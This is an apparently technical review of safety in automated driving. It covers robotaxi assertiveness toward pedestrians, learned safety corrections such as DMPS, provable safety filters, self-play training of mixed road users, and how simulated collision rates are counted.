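People can also fake intent. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a set of driving tests for AI agents, includes a pedestrian who either crosses or lurches toward the road and stops short. Game theorists call this kind of interaction a signaling game. A signal is most informative when faking it is risky, and stepping toward a car that might not stop is dangerous. If the car always stops, the step carries no risk, so it reveals less about what the person wants.

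### Trapped passengers and more assertive cars

Some people have already used robotaxis' caution against the passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how a man in San Francisco punched a Waymo's windows in January 2026 and threatened to kill the three people inside. The company told them it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes held another Waymo for around five minutes.

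These incidents show that one person can keep such a car from moving where a human driver might have driven off. But they were harassment, so they are not evidence of how often people step in front of robotaxis just to cross sooner.

Waymo has made its cars less deferential. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. A company manager argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), another manager said that the cars had to be "confidently assertive" for Waymo to expand in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front.

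Complaints about pedestrian safety continued. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents occurred in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

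The most serious pattern involved school buses. By early February 2026, people in Austin had reported at least 24 violations by Waymo vehicles around buses since the start of the school year, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Some happened after a software update meant to prevent them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had found a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then keep going. There are two informed guesses about the cause of the violations. The Verge links them to the push for assertiveness, while the robotics professor Missy Cummings suspects that the cars rely more than before on policies learned from human driving.

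### Assertive only toward cars

A designer can try to separate assertiveness toward vehicles from assertiveness toward people by giving the car a different role with each. The car could act as a leader toward other vehicles when it has priority, and always as a follower toward people. Assertiveness toward vehicles is safer because, at urban speeds, their occupants face a much lower risk of serious injury than people outside them.

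In practice, it is hard to make a car assertive with other vehicles without also making it assertive with pedestrians. A car that edges forward to claim its turn from another driver may also move into the path of someone on foot. Waymo says its car might not stop for a pedestrian if adjacent cars don't yield. This can be safer, since a stopped car can draw a person into the path of one in the next lane, but it also makes the car's treatment of pedestrians depend on other drivers' impatience. In a policy trained on human driving, the same network parameters may control how the car responds to both vehicles and pedestrians, so training that makes it bolder with vehicles could make it bolder with people.

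A separate limit could override the policy, letting the car claim a turn only if nobody could reach its path before it could stop. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s would have to be about 0.6 m from the path if the car is moving at 10 km/h, and 2.6 m away at 50 km/h. A child running at twice that speed would have to be twice as far away. The car could still move slowly past people at the curb, and could often start rolling behind a pedestrian who has just passed. The limit would not help passengers when someone deliberately blocks the car, unless the car could back away through a space clear of people.

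Overall crash figures cannot show whether such a limit works. Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers was 91% in Bindley's article and 95% in Carscoops' later *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That is evidence against a large rise in serious crashes, but a car could pass many more waiting pedestrians without hitting any of them. Before and after each software update, a developer would need to measure how often the car yields to people, including those who hesitate at the curb, because an assertive car is most likely to pass them.

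## Correcting a learned policy by its predicted risk

Song and Zhang's method, differentiable model predictive safety (DMPS), adjusts a trained policy's actions by degrees, whereas a limit that overrides the policy treats each action as either allowed or forbidden. Before a car or robot acts, its software predicts what will happen in the next second, rates the danger and shifts the action slightly in the safer direction.

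### From prediction to correction

The policy comes from MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), a standard method for training several agents together by trial and error. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal and loses a little for each time step, for jerky motion and for coming close to others. DMPS then adds a correction, which each agent recalculates every 100 milliseconds:

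1. The policy proposes an action, a.
2. A neural network compresses the agent's sensor data into 256 numbers, called the latent state.
3. A second network predicts the next latent state. It feeds each prediction back in until it has looked ten steps, or one second, ahead.
4. A third network, the safety critic, gives each predicted state a danger score of zero or more.
5. The agent keeps only the highest of these scores, J(a).
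6. The agent calculates how J would change if a changed slightly, and moves a in the direction that lowers J.

The corrected action is

a′ = a − η × dJ/da,

where the designer chooses the step size η. If a′ is beyond the agent's limits, the agent uses the nearest action within them. The slope dJ/da is cheap to compute because the whole chain from a to J consists of neural networks, and software can trace a small change through them just as it does in training.

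In Song and Zhang's own illustration, a policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the correction lowers this to 1.5. Some invented figures show how that could happen. A car is traveling at 36 km/h, 14 m from a robot that has stopped in its lane. If the car accelerates at a for one second, it covers 10 + a/2 meters, which leaves a gap of 4 − a/2. Suppose the danger score is 10 minus the gap in meters. The gap is smallest in the last predicted state, so

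J(a) = 10 − (4 − a/2) = 6 + a/2.

The slope is 0.5. With η at 1, the correction is 0.5 m/s², and the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.

This correction is in the right direction but far too small, because the car has to brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop short of the robot. If the policy kept proposing 2 m/s² and the correction stayed the same size, it would become too late to stop after 0.62 seconds instead of 0.59. A trained critic's score would probably rise more steeply as the gap closed, making later corrections larger. But the size of a correction depends on how quickly the score changes with the action, not on how high the score is. If the score levels off near its maximum, the correction shrinks when a collision is most likely.

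DMPS also divides collision avoidance between agents without anyone setting the shares. If a car and a robot had the same score and step size, the one whose acceleration had more effect on the danger would make the larger correction. This resembles allocation by capability, and harm affects the division only if the score includes it.

### Results at the simulated crossing

Song and Zhang tested DMPS at the standard crossing in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to 10 cars and 15 robots. They compared it with three other versions of MAPPO: one with no safety layer, one with a penalty for coming close to other agents, and one that forbade any action that would cause a collision if agents kept a constant velocity.

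| | All collisions | Car–robot collisions | Success rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 18.5% ± 2.4 | 12.1% ± 1.8 | 25.4% ± 3.1 | 12.5 s ± 1.3 |
| Proximity penalty | 11.2% ± 1.9 | 6.8% ± 1.1 | 52.3% ± 3.4 | 14.8 s ± 1.5 |
| Forbidden actions | 7.1% ± 1.3 | 3.5% ± 0.9 | 61.5% ± 2.6 | 18.2 s ± 2.1 |
| DMPS | 4.8% ± 0.8 | 2.9% ± 0.6 | 81.6% ± 2.2 | 14.2 s ± 1.2 |

DMPS had about a third fewer collisions than the best alternative, and its agents were delayed four seconds less. Song and Zhang attribute the shorter delay to smaller corrections. An agent forbidden to take a risky action often stops completely, while a DMPS agent may only slow down. They expect gentler driving to save energy as well, but report no energy figures.

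The comparison with the proximity penalty is the best guide to the correction's own effect, because DMPS agents also have such a penalty in their reward. If the two penalties were alike, the correction reduced collisions from 11.2% to 4.8%.

Song and Zhang call DMPS particularly effective against the most severe collisions, those between cars and robots. Their figures suggest otherwise. Subtracting car–robot collisions from the total leaves those between agents of the same kind:

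| | Forbidden actions | DMPS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car–robot collisions | 3.5% | 2.9% | 17% |
| All other collisions | 3.6% | 1.9% | 47% |

Almost three quarters of the improvement came from fewer collisions between two cars or two robots. The 17% drop in car–robot collisions may be due to chance, because the error ranges overlap. Car–robot collisions made up 49% of collisions under forbidden actions and 60% under DMPS.

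Little in the method specifically protects robots. Its safety constraint, that no two agents' outlines may overlap, is the same for every pair. Song and Zhang argue that the critic can learn the unequal vulnerability of cars and robots from data. But the critic learns to match a cost from the simulator, and they do not describe that cost as any higher when a car hits a robot.

The trained agents developed some habits of their own. Cars yielded to robots at certain conflict points, and faster agents tended to go first, though Song and Zhang do not say how often either happened. Letting faster agents go first generally favors cars, which would do the most harm in a collision.

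A designer could include harm in the score directly. If the score were ten times as high for a person as for a robot, the slope in the braking example would be 5, and the car would brake at 3 m/s² instead of accelerating at 1.5 m/s². Song and Zhang did not test this kind of weighting.

### What the percentages could mean

Song and Zhang do not say what their percentages are out of. If 4.8% is a share of simulation runs, about one run in 21 had a collision. If it is a share of agents, a run with 25 agents would average 1.2 agents in a collision, or about 0.6 collisions, which is more than twelve times as many as in the first case. They also do not give the number of runs or say whether the ± figures are standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals.

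The collision and success rates do not add up to 100% either. If both use the same total, 14% of cases with DMPS ended in neither success nor a collision, as did 31% of those with forbidden actions and 56% of those with no safety layer. Some of those agents may have run out of time or blocked one another. The average delay may cover only agents that arrived, which could explain why the version with the lowest success rate also had the shortest delay.

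*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a study of learned safety filters for robots, counts successes, failures and incomplete runs separately. In one test, the filter with the fewest failures often left the robot arm stalled. That filter would have looked best if judged by collision rate alone.

Song and Zhang also tested DMPS with parts removed:

| | All collisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
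| Full DMPS | 4.8% ± 0.8 | 81.6% ± 2.2 |
| Fixed push instead of the calculated slope | 6.1% ± 1.1 | 68.4% ± 3.5 |
| No prediction, only the current state scored | 9.2% ± 1.5 | 51.6% ± 3.8 |

Using the slope clearly improved the success rate, but its effect on collisions is less certain because the ranges overlap. Prediction seems to matter more, although this test is hard to interpret. The version without prediction scores the current state, which does not depend on the action the agent is about to take, so the score has no slope with respect to that action. Song and Zhang do not explain how this version corrected anything. Its success rate was almost the same as with the proximity penalty alone, as one would expect if it made no corrections.

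They did not report car–robot collisions for these versions, so it is unclear which part of DMPS protects robots, if either does.

### One second of foresight

DMPS predicts one second ahead. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m in that time, barely more than the 13.5 m it needs to stop with a delay of one time step. If a robot appears at the limit of the prediction, the car can do almost nothing except brake fully at once, whereas DMPS is designed to make small corrections.

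Song and Zhang describe an agent that notices a robot one second ahead and slows at about 1 m/s² rather than braking later at 4 m/s². From 50 km/h, slowing at 1 m/s² would delay the car's arrival at the conflict point by only 0.04 seconds. The robot would move 5 cm in that time, so the delay would help only if the robot was already almost clear.

A one-second prediction is more adequate at lower speeds. At 30 km/h, it covers 8.3 m, and the car needs 5.2 m to stop, including the delay. Braking from 50 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s² would take 32 m, so the prediction would need to cover 2.3 seconds.

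Foresight can also come from the critic or the policy. A critic that has learned which states tend to lead to collisions can give a state a high risk score before anything has gone wrong. Song and Zhang found that trained cars began slowing for robots well before a conflict became critical.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes such a critic, trained to estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright for a set number of time steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. A car at an intersection needs a horizon longer than half a second, which could bring the same difficulties.

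### Making the correction large enough

A single step of fixed size may leave an action unsafe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, repeat the step until the predicted danger falls below a threshold, up to a maximum of 20 times. They also rescale the slope, so a nearly flat score still produces a full step. In one task, five steps were usually enough. The procedure does not always find a safe action, however, and it depends heavily on the policy it starts from. The task was to keep a simulated four-legged robot below a speed limit:

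| | Time steps above the speed limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 95.3% |
| Ordinary policy with corrections | 38.9% |
| Policy trained with a safety penalty | 5.1% |
| Policy trained with a safety penalty, with corrections | 0.6% |

Corrections worked well only when the policy was already close to safe. This suggests that DMPS depends on its proximity penalty as well as its critic.

Ju and colleagues instead calculate the required step size. They assume that the score changes linearly with the action near the proposed action, and divide the shortfall in safety by the slope. Suppose the car in the braking example must have a gap of at least 5 m after one second. If it accelerated at 2 m/s², the gap would be 3 m, which is 2 m too small. Each 1 m/s² of braking adds 0.5 m, so the car has to reduce its acceleration by 4 m/s², which means braking at 2 m/s². After one second it would be traveling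 at 8 m/s with 5 m left, and could stop in 4 m.

The correction is only as good as its straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate as the correction grows. Ju and colleagues therefore train the policy to propose actions that need little correction. They also warn that an inaccurate model of the robot's motion can push the action in the wrong direction.

### When the learned model is wrong

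All these corrections rely on learned predictions or scores. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) proves that restricting a policy with a safety critic keeps the probability of failure below a chosen limit. The proof assumes that the critic estimates that probability correctly, and the paper does not show how to get a critic that accurate.

Cao and Bansal simulated a car entering a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three existing types of learned filter failed to prevent a collision. One of them treats disagreement among several models as a warning, but the models all made the same mistake. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When recent prediction errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible states and uses the most dangerous one. With this filter, the car turned away in time, but the method reacts to errors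 after they occur and does not guarantee safety.

Situations missing from the training data can produce stranger errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model trained without examples of a robot entering a danger zone. It predicted that a robot entering one would jump to a safe place. A DMPS car trained only among cars and delivery robots would similarly lack data on children running into the road.

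Compressing the sensor data can also discard information needed to judge risk. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe situation can end up with the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. If DMPS's 256 numbers did not distinguish a delivery robot from a crouching person, the critic could not give the person a higher score.

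### Filters that carry guarantees

Other safety filters can guarantee that an agent stays safe, but only under stated assumptions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a strict guarantee needs a model that covers everything relevant the real system might do, including disturbances. The forbidden-actions method in Song and Zhang's test does not meet this condition because it assumes constant velocity, so it would predict that a robot waiting at the curb will stay there. Song and Zhang did not compare DMPS with any filter that guarantees safety.

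*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to control barrier functions. Reachability analysis works backward from collisions to find every state from which one is unavoidable. A predictive safety filter allows an action only if the agent would still have a complete backup plan that ends in a safe state. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as possible to preserve such a plan. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), an agent that cannot find a new plan follows the last one it found.

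DMPS does not require a plan to end safely, so it can approve a second in which nothing goes wrong but which leaves the car moving too fast to stop in time. A car's backup plan could end with the car stopped before the robot's corridor. At 50 km/h, stopping takes 1.7 seconds, so the plan would have to be at least that long. A delivery robot needs a much longer plan because it cannot safely stop in a traffic lane. Its plan has to end before the first lane or beyond the last, and crossing all four from a standstill takes 10.8 seconds, or 108 time steps.

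| | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Song and Zhang's single step | The predictions and scores are accurate, and a small correction is enough |
| Reachability analysis | The agents' motion is known and needs only a few variables to describe |
| Control barrier function | A valid function exists, and the agent can always brake or turn hard enough to satisfy it |
| Predictive safety filter | The model is accurate or its errors have known limits, and the agent starts with a backup plan |

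The guarantees fail if these assumptions are wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back toward states where the filter works.

Collisions are harder to avoid when more than two agents meet. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of three air taxis. Any two could have avoided a collision on their own, but the three together could not keep the required distance because avoiding one aircraft brought another too close. A car faces the same conflict when it brakes for a robot with another car close behind. With 10 cars and 15 robots there are 300 pairs, and checking every combination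 of three or more is impractical.

DMPS does not solve this either, because it corrects only for the single most dangerous moment it predicts. But a learned policy can help agents avoid such situations. Choi and colleagues trained theirs to avoid having more than one other aircraft within a certain range at once, and used a guaranteed filter for the most urgent pair.

At a crossing, the learned policy and its small corrections could similarly handle early, gentle adjustments, while a predictive filter would make sure that the car could always stop. As with responsibility shares, the filter could assume some cooperation from other vehicles but much less from pedestrians.

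## Training vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together

A learned policy can be unreliable in encounters that its training did not include. Self-play is one way to include cyclists and pedestrians. The policy being trained controls every agent in the simulation, choosing each agent's action at each step from what that agent observes. Training adjusts the policy's network to earn more reward. Because the same policy controls all the traffic, the road users that each agent encounters become more capable as the policy improves.

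Self-play does not require recordings of human traffic, and the simulated road users react to one another, which road users replayed from recordings cannot do. But each agent learns to deal only with the others in its simulation. If those are all cars, or all equally careful, its policy may not work well with other kinds of road users.

### One policy for every road user

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a single policy over 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world held up to 150 agents, ranging in size from pedestrians to large vehicles.

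The network receives the size of the agent it controls, how strongly that agent responds to the controls, and the weights in its reward. For example, one agent may lose a lot for a collision and another almost nothing. Like the identifying tags in the policy-sharing game, these inputs let agents share a network without all behaving alike. An agent observes its neighbors' sizes, positions and velocities, but not their goals or reward weights, so it can't tell in advance whether an approaching driver is careful.

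Gigaflow also includes deliberate mistakes. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. In 20% of training episodes all the traffic lights are off, which makes every intersection unregulated.

The agents differ much less in how they move. All of them use the same car-like model, so a pedestrian is in effect a car that can be as short as 80 cm and cannot step sideways. The published settings give every agent, even the small ones, a top speed from the same range of 48 to 108 km/h.

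The collision penalty also ignores the type of agent. It is

α + 0.1v,

where v is the agent's own speed in meters per second and α is a weight between 0 and 3. Hitting a pedestrian costs a car as much as hitting a parked van. Even the speed term has little effect. With α at 3, the penalty is 3.7 at 24 km/h and 4.4 at 50 km/h, a rise of 20%. Over the same range, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises from 10% to 55%, according to Monfort and Mueller's formula. A policy trained on this penalty has good reason to avoid collisions but little reason to make an unavoidable one slower.

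### Three million kilometers between incidents

In a long simulated test, Gigaflow's agents traveled more than 3 million km on average, equivalent to 17.5 years of nonstop driving, before they hit something or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. The simulated count is stricter in one respect, since it includes contacts too minor to report.

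However, the test was much easier than a crossing with mixed traffic. Every agent was 2 to 5.5 m long and at least 1.5 m wide, so there were no pedestrians, bicycles or large trucks. All agents had the highest collision weight, and the traffic lights worked. The result is strong evidence that very careful copies of one driver can share roads with signals, but it is little evidence of how unequal agents would behave where nothing assigns priority.

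Other researchers' tests exposed Gigaflow to pedestrians and cyclists. In the CARLA driving simulator, 20% of its recorded infractions happened when a pedestrian or cyclist darted into the road and did not react to the car's attempt to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame the test, and argue that a policy could prevent these collisions only by adapting to that kind of scenario. That may be true of some of the collisions, but children also run into real roads, and a car that slowed down near people at the curb would hit fewer of them, and at lower speeds.

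### Driving among strangers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how often a driving policy trained through self-play caused collisions. It almost never caused one among copies of itself, but it did so roughly ten times as often or more among vehicles that followed a standard formula for keeping to a lane and adjusting speed to the vehicle ahead. Training for up to 100 billion agent steps did not close the gap.

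The policy was also tested on 1,000 difficult scenes, with each drive scored from 0 to 100. A drive scored zero if the policy caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal, and otherwise earned points for comfort and lane-keeping. The policy averaged 59 among copies of itself, 45 among the formula-driven vehicles and 37 among replayed recordings of human drivers. The last figure somewhat understates how well the policy drives, because replayed drivers can't brake in response to it.

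Distelzweig and colleagues trained this policy with fixed reward weights. They credit Gigaflow's varied weights with narrowing the gap, though this took far more training. Their comparison changed only the vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded paths. It therefore shows that a varied mix of drivers matters, but doesn't test the effect of a varied mix of road users.

### Different motion and rewards for each type

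SHRED, which Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, developed at the company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, gives each type of road user its own motion and rewards. Its main settings are:

| | Vehicle | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Car-like | Bicycle-like | Can turn on the spot, but moves only in the direction they face |
| Top speed | 36–108 km/h | 25–47 km/h | 11 km/h |
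| Strongest braking | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | Can stop within one time step |
| Collision weight | 2–4, doubled if the other party is a pedestrian | 1–3 | 0.5–2 |
| Where the reward encourages them to be | In the middle of a lane | Near the edge of the road | Off the road or on a crosswalk |

Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share the part of the network that processes information about the road and nearby agents. Each type has its own memory, outputs for choosing actions and estimate of future reward. A pedestrian and a car can therefore learn from the same scenes and still respond to them differently.

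Each party to a collision receives its own penalty. With average weights, a car that hits a pedestrian loses 6 points, plus an amount for its speed, and the pedestrian loses 1.25. The car's penalty is therefore about five times the pedestrian's. This resembles allocation by harm, because the more dangerous party has the stronger reason to avoid the collision, but in a real collision the pedestrian has more to lose. SHRED's pedestrians may therefore take risks that most real people wouldn't, which could give the cars useful practice but makes the pedestrians less realistic.

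A car receives the same penalty for hitting a cyclist as for hitting another car, although the cyclist is far more likely to be hurt. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is only twice as large, even though a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 50 km/h is more than five times a car occupant's.

### What separate types added

Chang and colleagues first tested how closely SHRED's traffic resembles real traffic. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a policy receives the first second or so of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The realism score is higher when the speeds, distances and other features of what really happened are common in the simulations. The practical range is narrower than 0 to 1. On the difficult scenes Distelzweig and colleagues selected, the recorded traffic itself scored 0.80 and random motion scored 0.41.

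Chang and colleagues then made the types more alike and trained again. They gave every type the pedestrian's motion, or the vehicle's rewards, or both:

| | All road users | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate motion and rewards | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Same motion for all | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Same rewards for all | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
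| Same motion and rewards for all | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

Either change alone caused a drop of less than 0.01, but the two together caused a drop of 0.035. The version in the last row also gave all types the same policy components, so some of that drop may come from sharing the network. An earlier method, *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that sharing could have this effect. Removing its separate action outputs lowered the realism of pedestrians and cyclists from 0.729 to 0.685, with no change to anyone's rewards.

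The third row gives the clearest evidence that other road users affect how cars learn to drive. The cars in that version kept their own motion and rewards, and only the pedestrians and cyclists changed, yet the cars' score fell from 0.742 to 0.733. The drop is small, and SHRED reports no margins of error for these scores, so it could be due to chance.

A policy with a high realism score is also not necessarily safe, because the score measures similarity to recordings, as *SPACeR* points out. When sensor noise makes two road users in a recording appear to collide, a policy scores higher if it repeats the collision.

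The planning results are more relevant to a car sharing a crossing. Chang and colleagues used SHRED to drive one car in InterPlan, a set of difficult situations including jaywalking pedestrians, construction zones and accident sites. They compared it with a policy that was trained to control only vehicles, with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists around them.

| | 80 official scenarios | All 335 scenarios |
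|---|---|---|
| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| Vehicle-only training | 54.19 | 66.65 |

If the 80 official scenarios are among the 335 and all count equally, the two policies averaged 71.0 and 70.6 on the other 255. Nearly all the benefit of mixed training would then appear in the official set, which has the most interaction with other road users. One would expect this if the policy had learned something about dealing with pedestrians and cyclists. But a 13-point lead on 80 scenarios is equivalent to about 11 more scenarios with full marks instead of zero, so a larger test would be worthwhile.

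Neither score measures injuries. InterPlan's score combines collisions with progress, comfort and other aspects of driving, so a car can gain points for getting past an obstacle as well as for avoiding collisions.

The results also do not show whether the doubled penalty protects pedestrians, because no test, including those in the paper's appendix, removes only the doubling. The vehicle-only policy had the same vehicle rewards as SHRED, so the penalty cannot explain the difference between them. A direct test would train two otherwise identical policies, one with the doubling and one without, and compare how often and how fast their cars hit pedestrians.

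### Priority without a rule

Some group behavior appears in self-play without being rewarded. When Chang and colleagues raised the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, more of them walked close together and in the same direction. But the comparison was with pedestrians who stood still, and people who share a sidewalk would tend to line up even if they ignored one another, so this is weak evidence of cooperation.

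Priority at a crossing is a harder case, because it matters who yields as well as whether somebody does. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. Each training scene covered 200 by 200 meters and included 32 vehicles, ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus, as well as pedestrians who followed fixed paths. Traffic lights were off in half the episodes. The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians or at stop lines, which marked both stop and yield signs on the map.

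The researchers then set up 63 encounters in which a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, though with so few encounters the true collision rate could still be as high as about 5%. The vehicle on the main road yielded in 59% of encounters and the one on the side road in 41%.

Under the usual rule, the side-road vehicle should have yielded every time. The policy had learned that one vehicle must give way, but its choice of which one was not clearly different from chance. The outcomes were not random, however, because when the researchers hid the stop lines and reran the encounters, the same vehicle yielded in all but one. Something other than the stop lines, perhaps the vehicles' speeds and positions or the shape of the road, determined the order.

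This works among copies, which share a convention, but it could fail with a human driver on the main road, who expects to go first. In 59% of these encounters, the policy's side-road vehicle went first, and it would have to notice in time that the human was not going to slow down. Tests in CARLA, where simpler software controlled the other vehicles, suggest that this is a danger. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 cases in which a policy broke a stop-sign rule. In 62% it had no one to give way to, and in 24% it yielded but stopped in the wrong place. In the other 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

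Tartu also has small residential crossings where drivers must yield to traffic from the right. These are the most similar to unregulated intersections, but the published tests do not measure whether the policy learned that rule.

The policy treated pedestrians just as inconsistently. In 64 scenes with a person waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39%. When the person walked across instead, the results were:

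| What the car did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove over the crosswalk in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues count the first two as yielding, which gives 85%. But passing behind someone is safe only if they keep walking. The pedestrians in training never hesitated or turned back, so the policy could not learn that people sometimes do. Someone who noticed the car late and stepped back could move into its path.

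The real car's sensors do not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the researchers also left object type out of the policy's observations. The policy had to infer the type from size and speed, and may not have identified a pedestrian as one.

More training might make the policy more consistent. The version in these tests learned from 57 years of simulated driving, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow, and its network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. But if letting the side road go first doesn't lower either car's reward, more training gives the policy no incentive to favor the legal order. Chang and colleagues similarly warn that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if SHRED's rewards don't include them.

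Adding a rule to the reward can create loopholes. The policy lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lanes entering the intersection, so some vehicles drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalizing cars that pass waiting pedestrians, a rule that is fairly easy to define. They have found no general way to detect whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and propose learning such behavior from human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes this approach.

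### When one party takes less care

As in Gigaflow, each vehicle in the Tartu simulation had a weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that determined how much it lost in a collision. In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a weight below 0.1. If the weights of vehicles on the road had the same distribution as the draw, only 19% of pairs would include such a vehicle. The next table breaks this down, assuming that the 49% includes collisions in which both weights were below 0.1.

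| Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collisions relative to share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 |

A pair with one careless driver was three to four times as likely to collide as a pair with none. Sisask and colleagues found that once one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. They suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, and that one driver acting alone has limited ability to prevent it.

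The simulation may exaggerate the effect, because a collision ended the run of any vehicle with a weight of 0.5 or more, while vehicles with lower weights could carry on and crash again. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from responsibility shares. If one party does nothing to avoid a collision, the other has to do all the avoiding and may not be able to.

When agents have different dynamics, it therefore matters which one is careless. In the earlier example, the car could do all the avoiding, but the delivery robot could do at most a sixth of it. A cyclist in front of an inattentive truck driver may be as helpless as the robot, and would also be the one hurt.

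A developer can train a car among careless agents of every type and then give it a high collision weight for actual use. Gigaflow and the Tartu policies allow this because the weight is an input that developers can change without retraining. SHRED's vehicles get less practice with careless agents, since no vehicle in its training has a collision weight below 2. But a high weight makes only the automated car careful, so at a crossing shared with human drivers, a pedestrian's safety would still depend on the least careful of those drivers.

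## Collision rates in simulation and on the street

Researchers usually summarize the safety of a planner or policy by its collision rate. In simulations, collisions often occur in several percent of runs. On the street, a robotaxi may travel more than two million kilometers between crashes that injure anyone. Better driving may explain part of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things.

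### What a simulated collision rate counts

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can change the rate by a large factor. Suppose researchers simulate a crossing with eight vehicles 100 times, and two runs end in a collision between two vehicles. The rate is 2% of runs, 0.5% of vehicles (4 of 800) or 0.07% of pairs of vehicles (2 of 2,800). Longer runs or heavier traffic would raise the rate per run even if the driving were no worse.

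Some studies separate the collisions that the tested car caused from the rest. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* uses a test from the NAVSIM driving benchmark, in which the car counts as at fault if it was moving toward a road user in front of it. A car that another driver hits from behind is not at fault under this test, which is usually fair. However, the car also wouldn't count as at fault if it pulled out so close in front of a cyclist that the cyclist ran into it.

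Collisions are rare with a good planner, so researchers often count near misses as well. Time to collision is how long two agents have before they collide if both keep their speed and direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one agent leaving a conflict area and the other entering it. If a delivery robot leaves a lane 0.8 seconds before a car reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Time to collision can miss this encounter, because the two would not have collided if both had kept their speed and direction.

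Mertens and Buchholz treat a post-encroachment time below one second as critical, as do Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025) in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*. But one second gives some agents less margin than others. At 50 km/h, the standard car can just stop for a robot that stalls one second ahead, while the loaded truck that Islam and colleagues modeled would hit the robot at about 35 km/h.

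None of these measures includes severity. A bump that scratches a delivery robot and a collision that kills a pedestrian each count as one.

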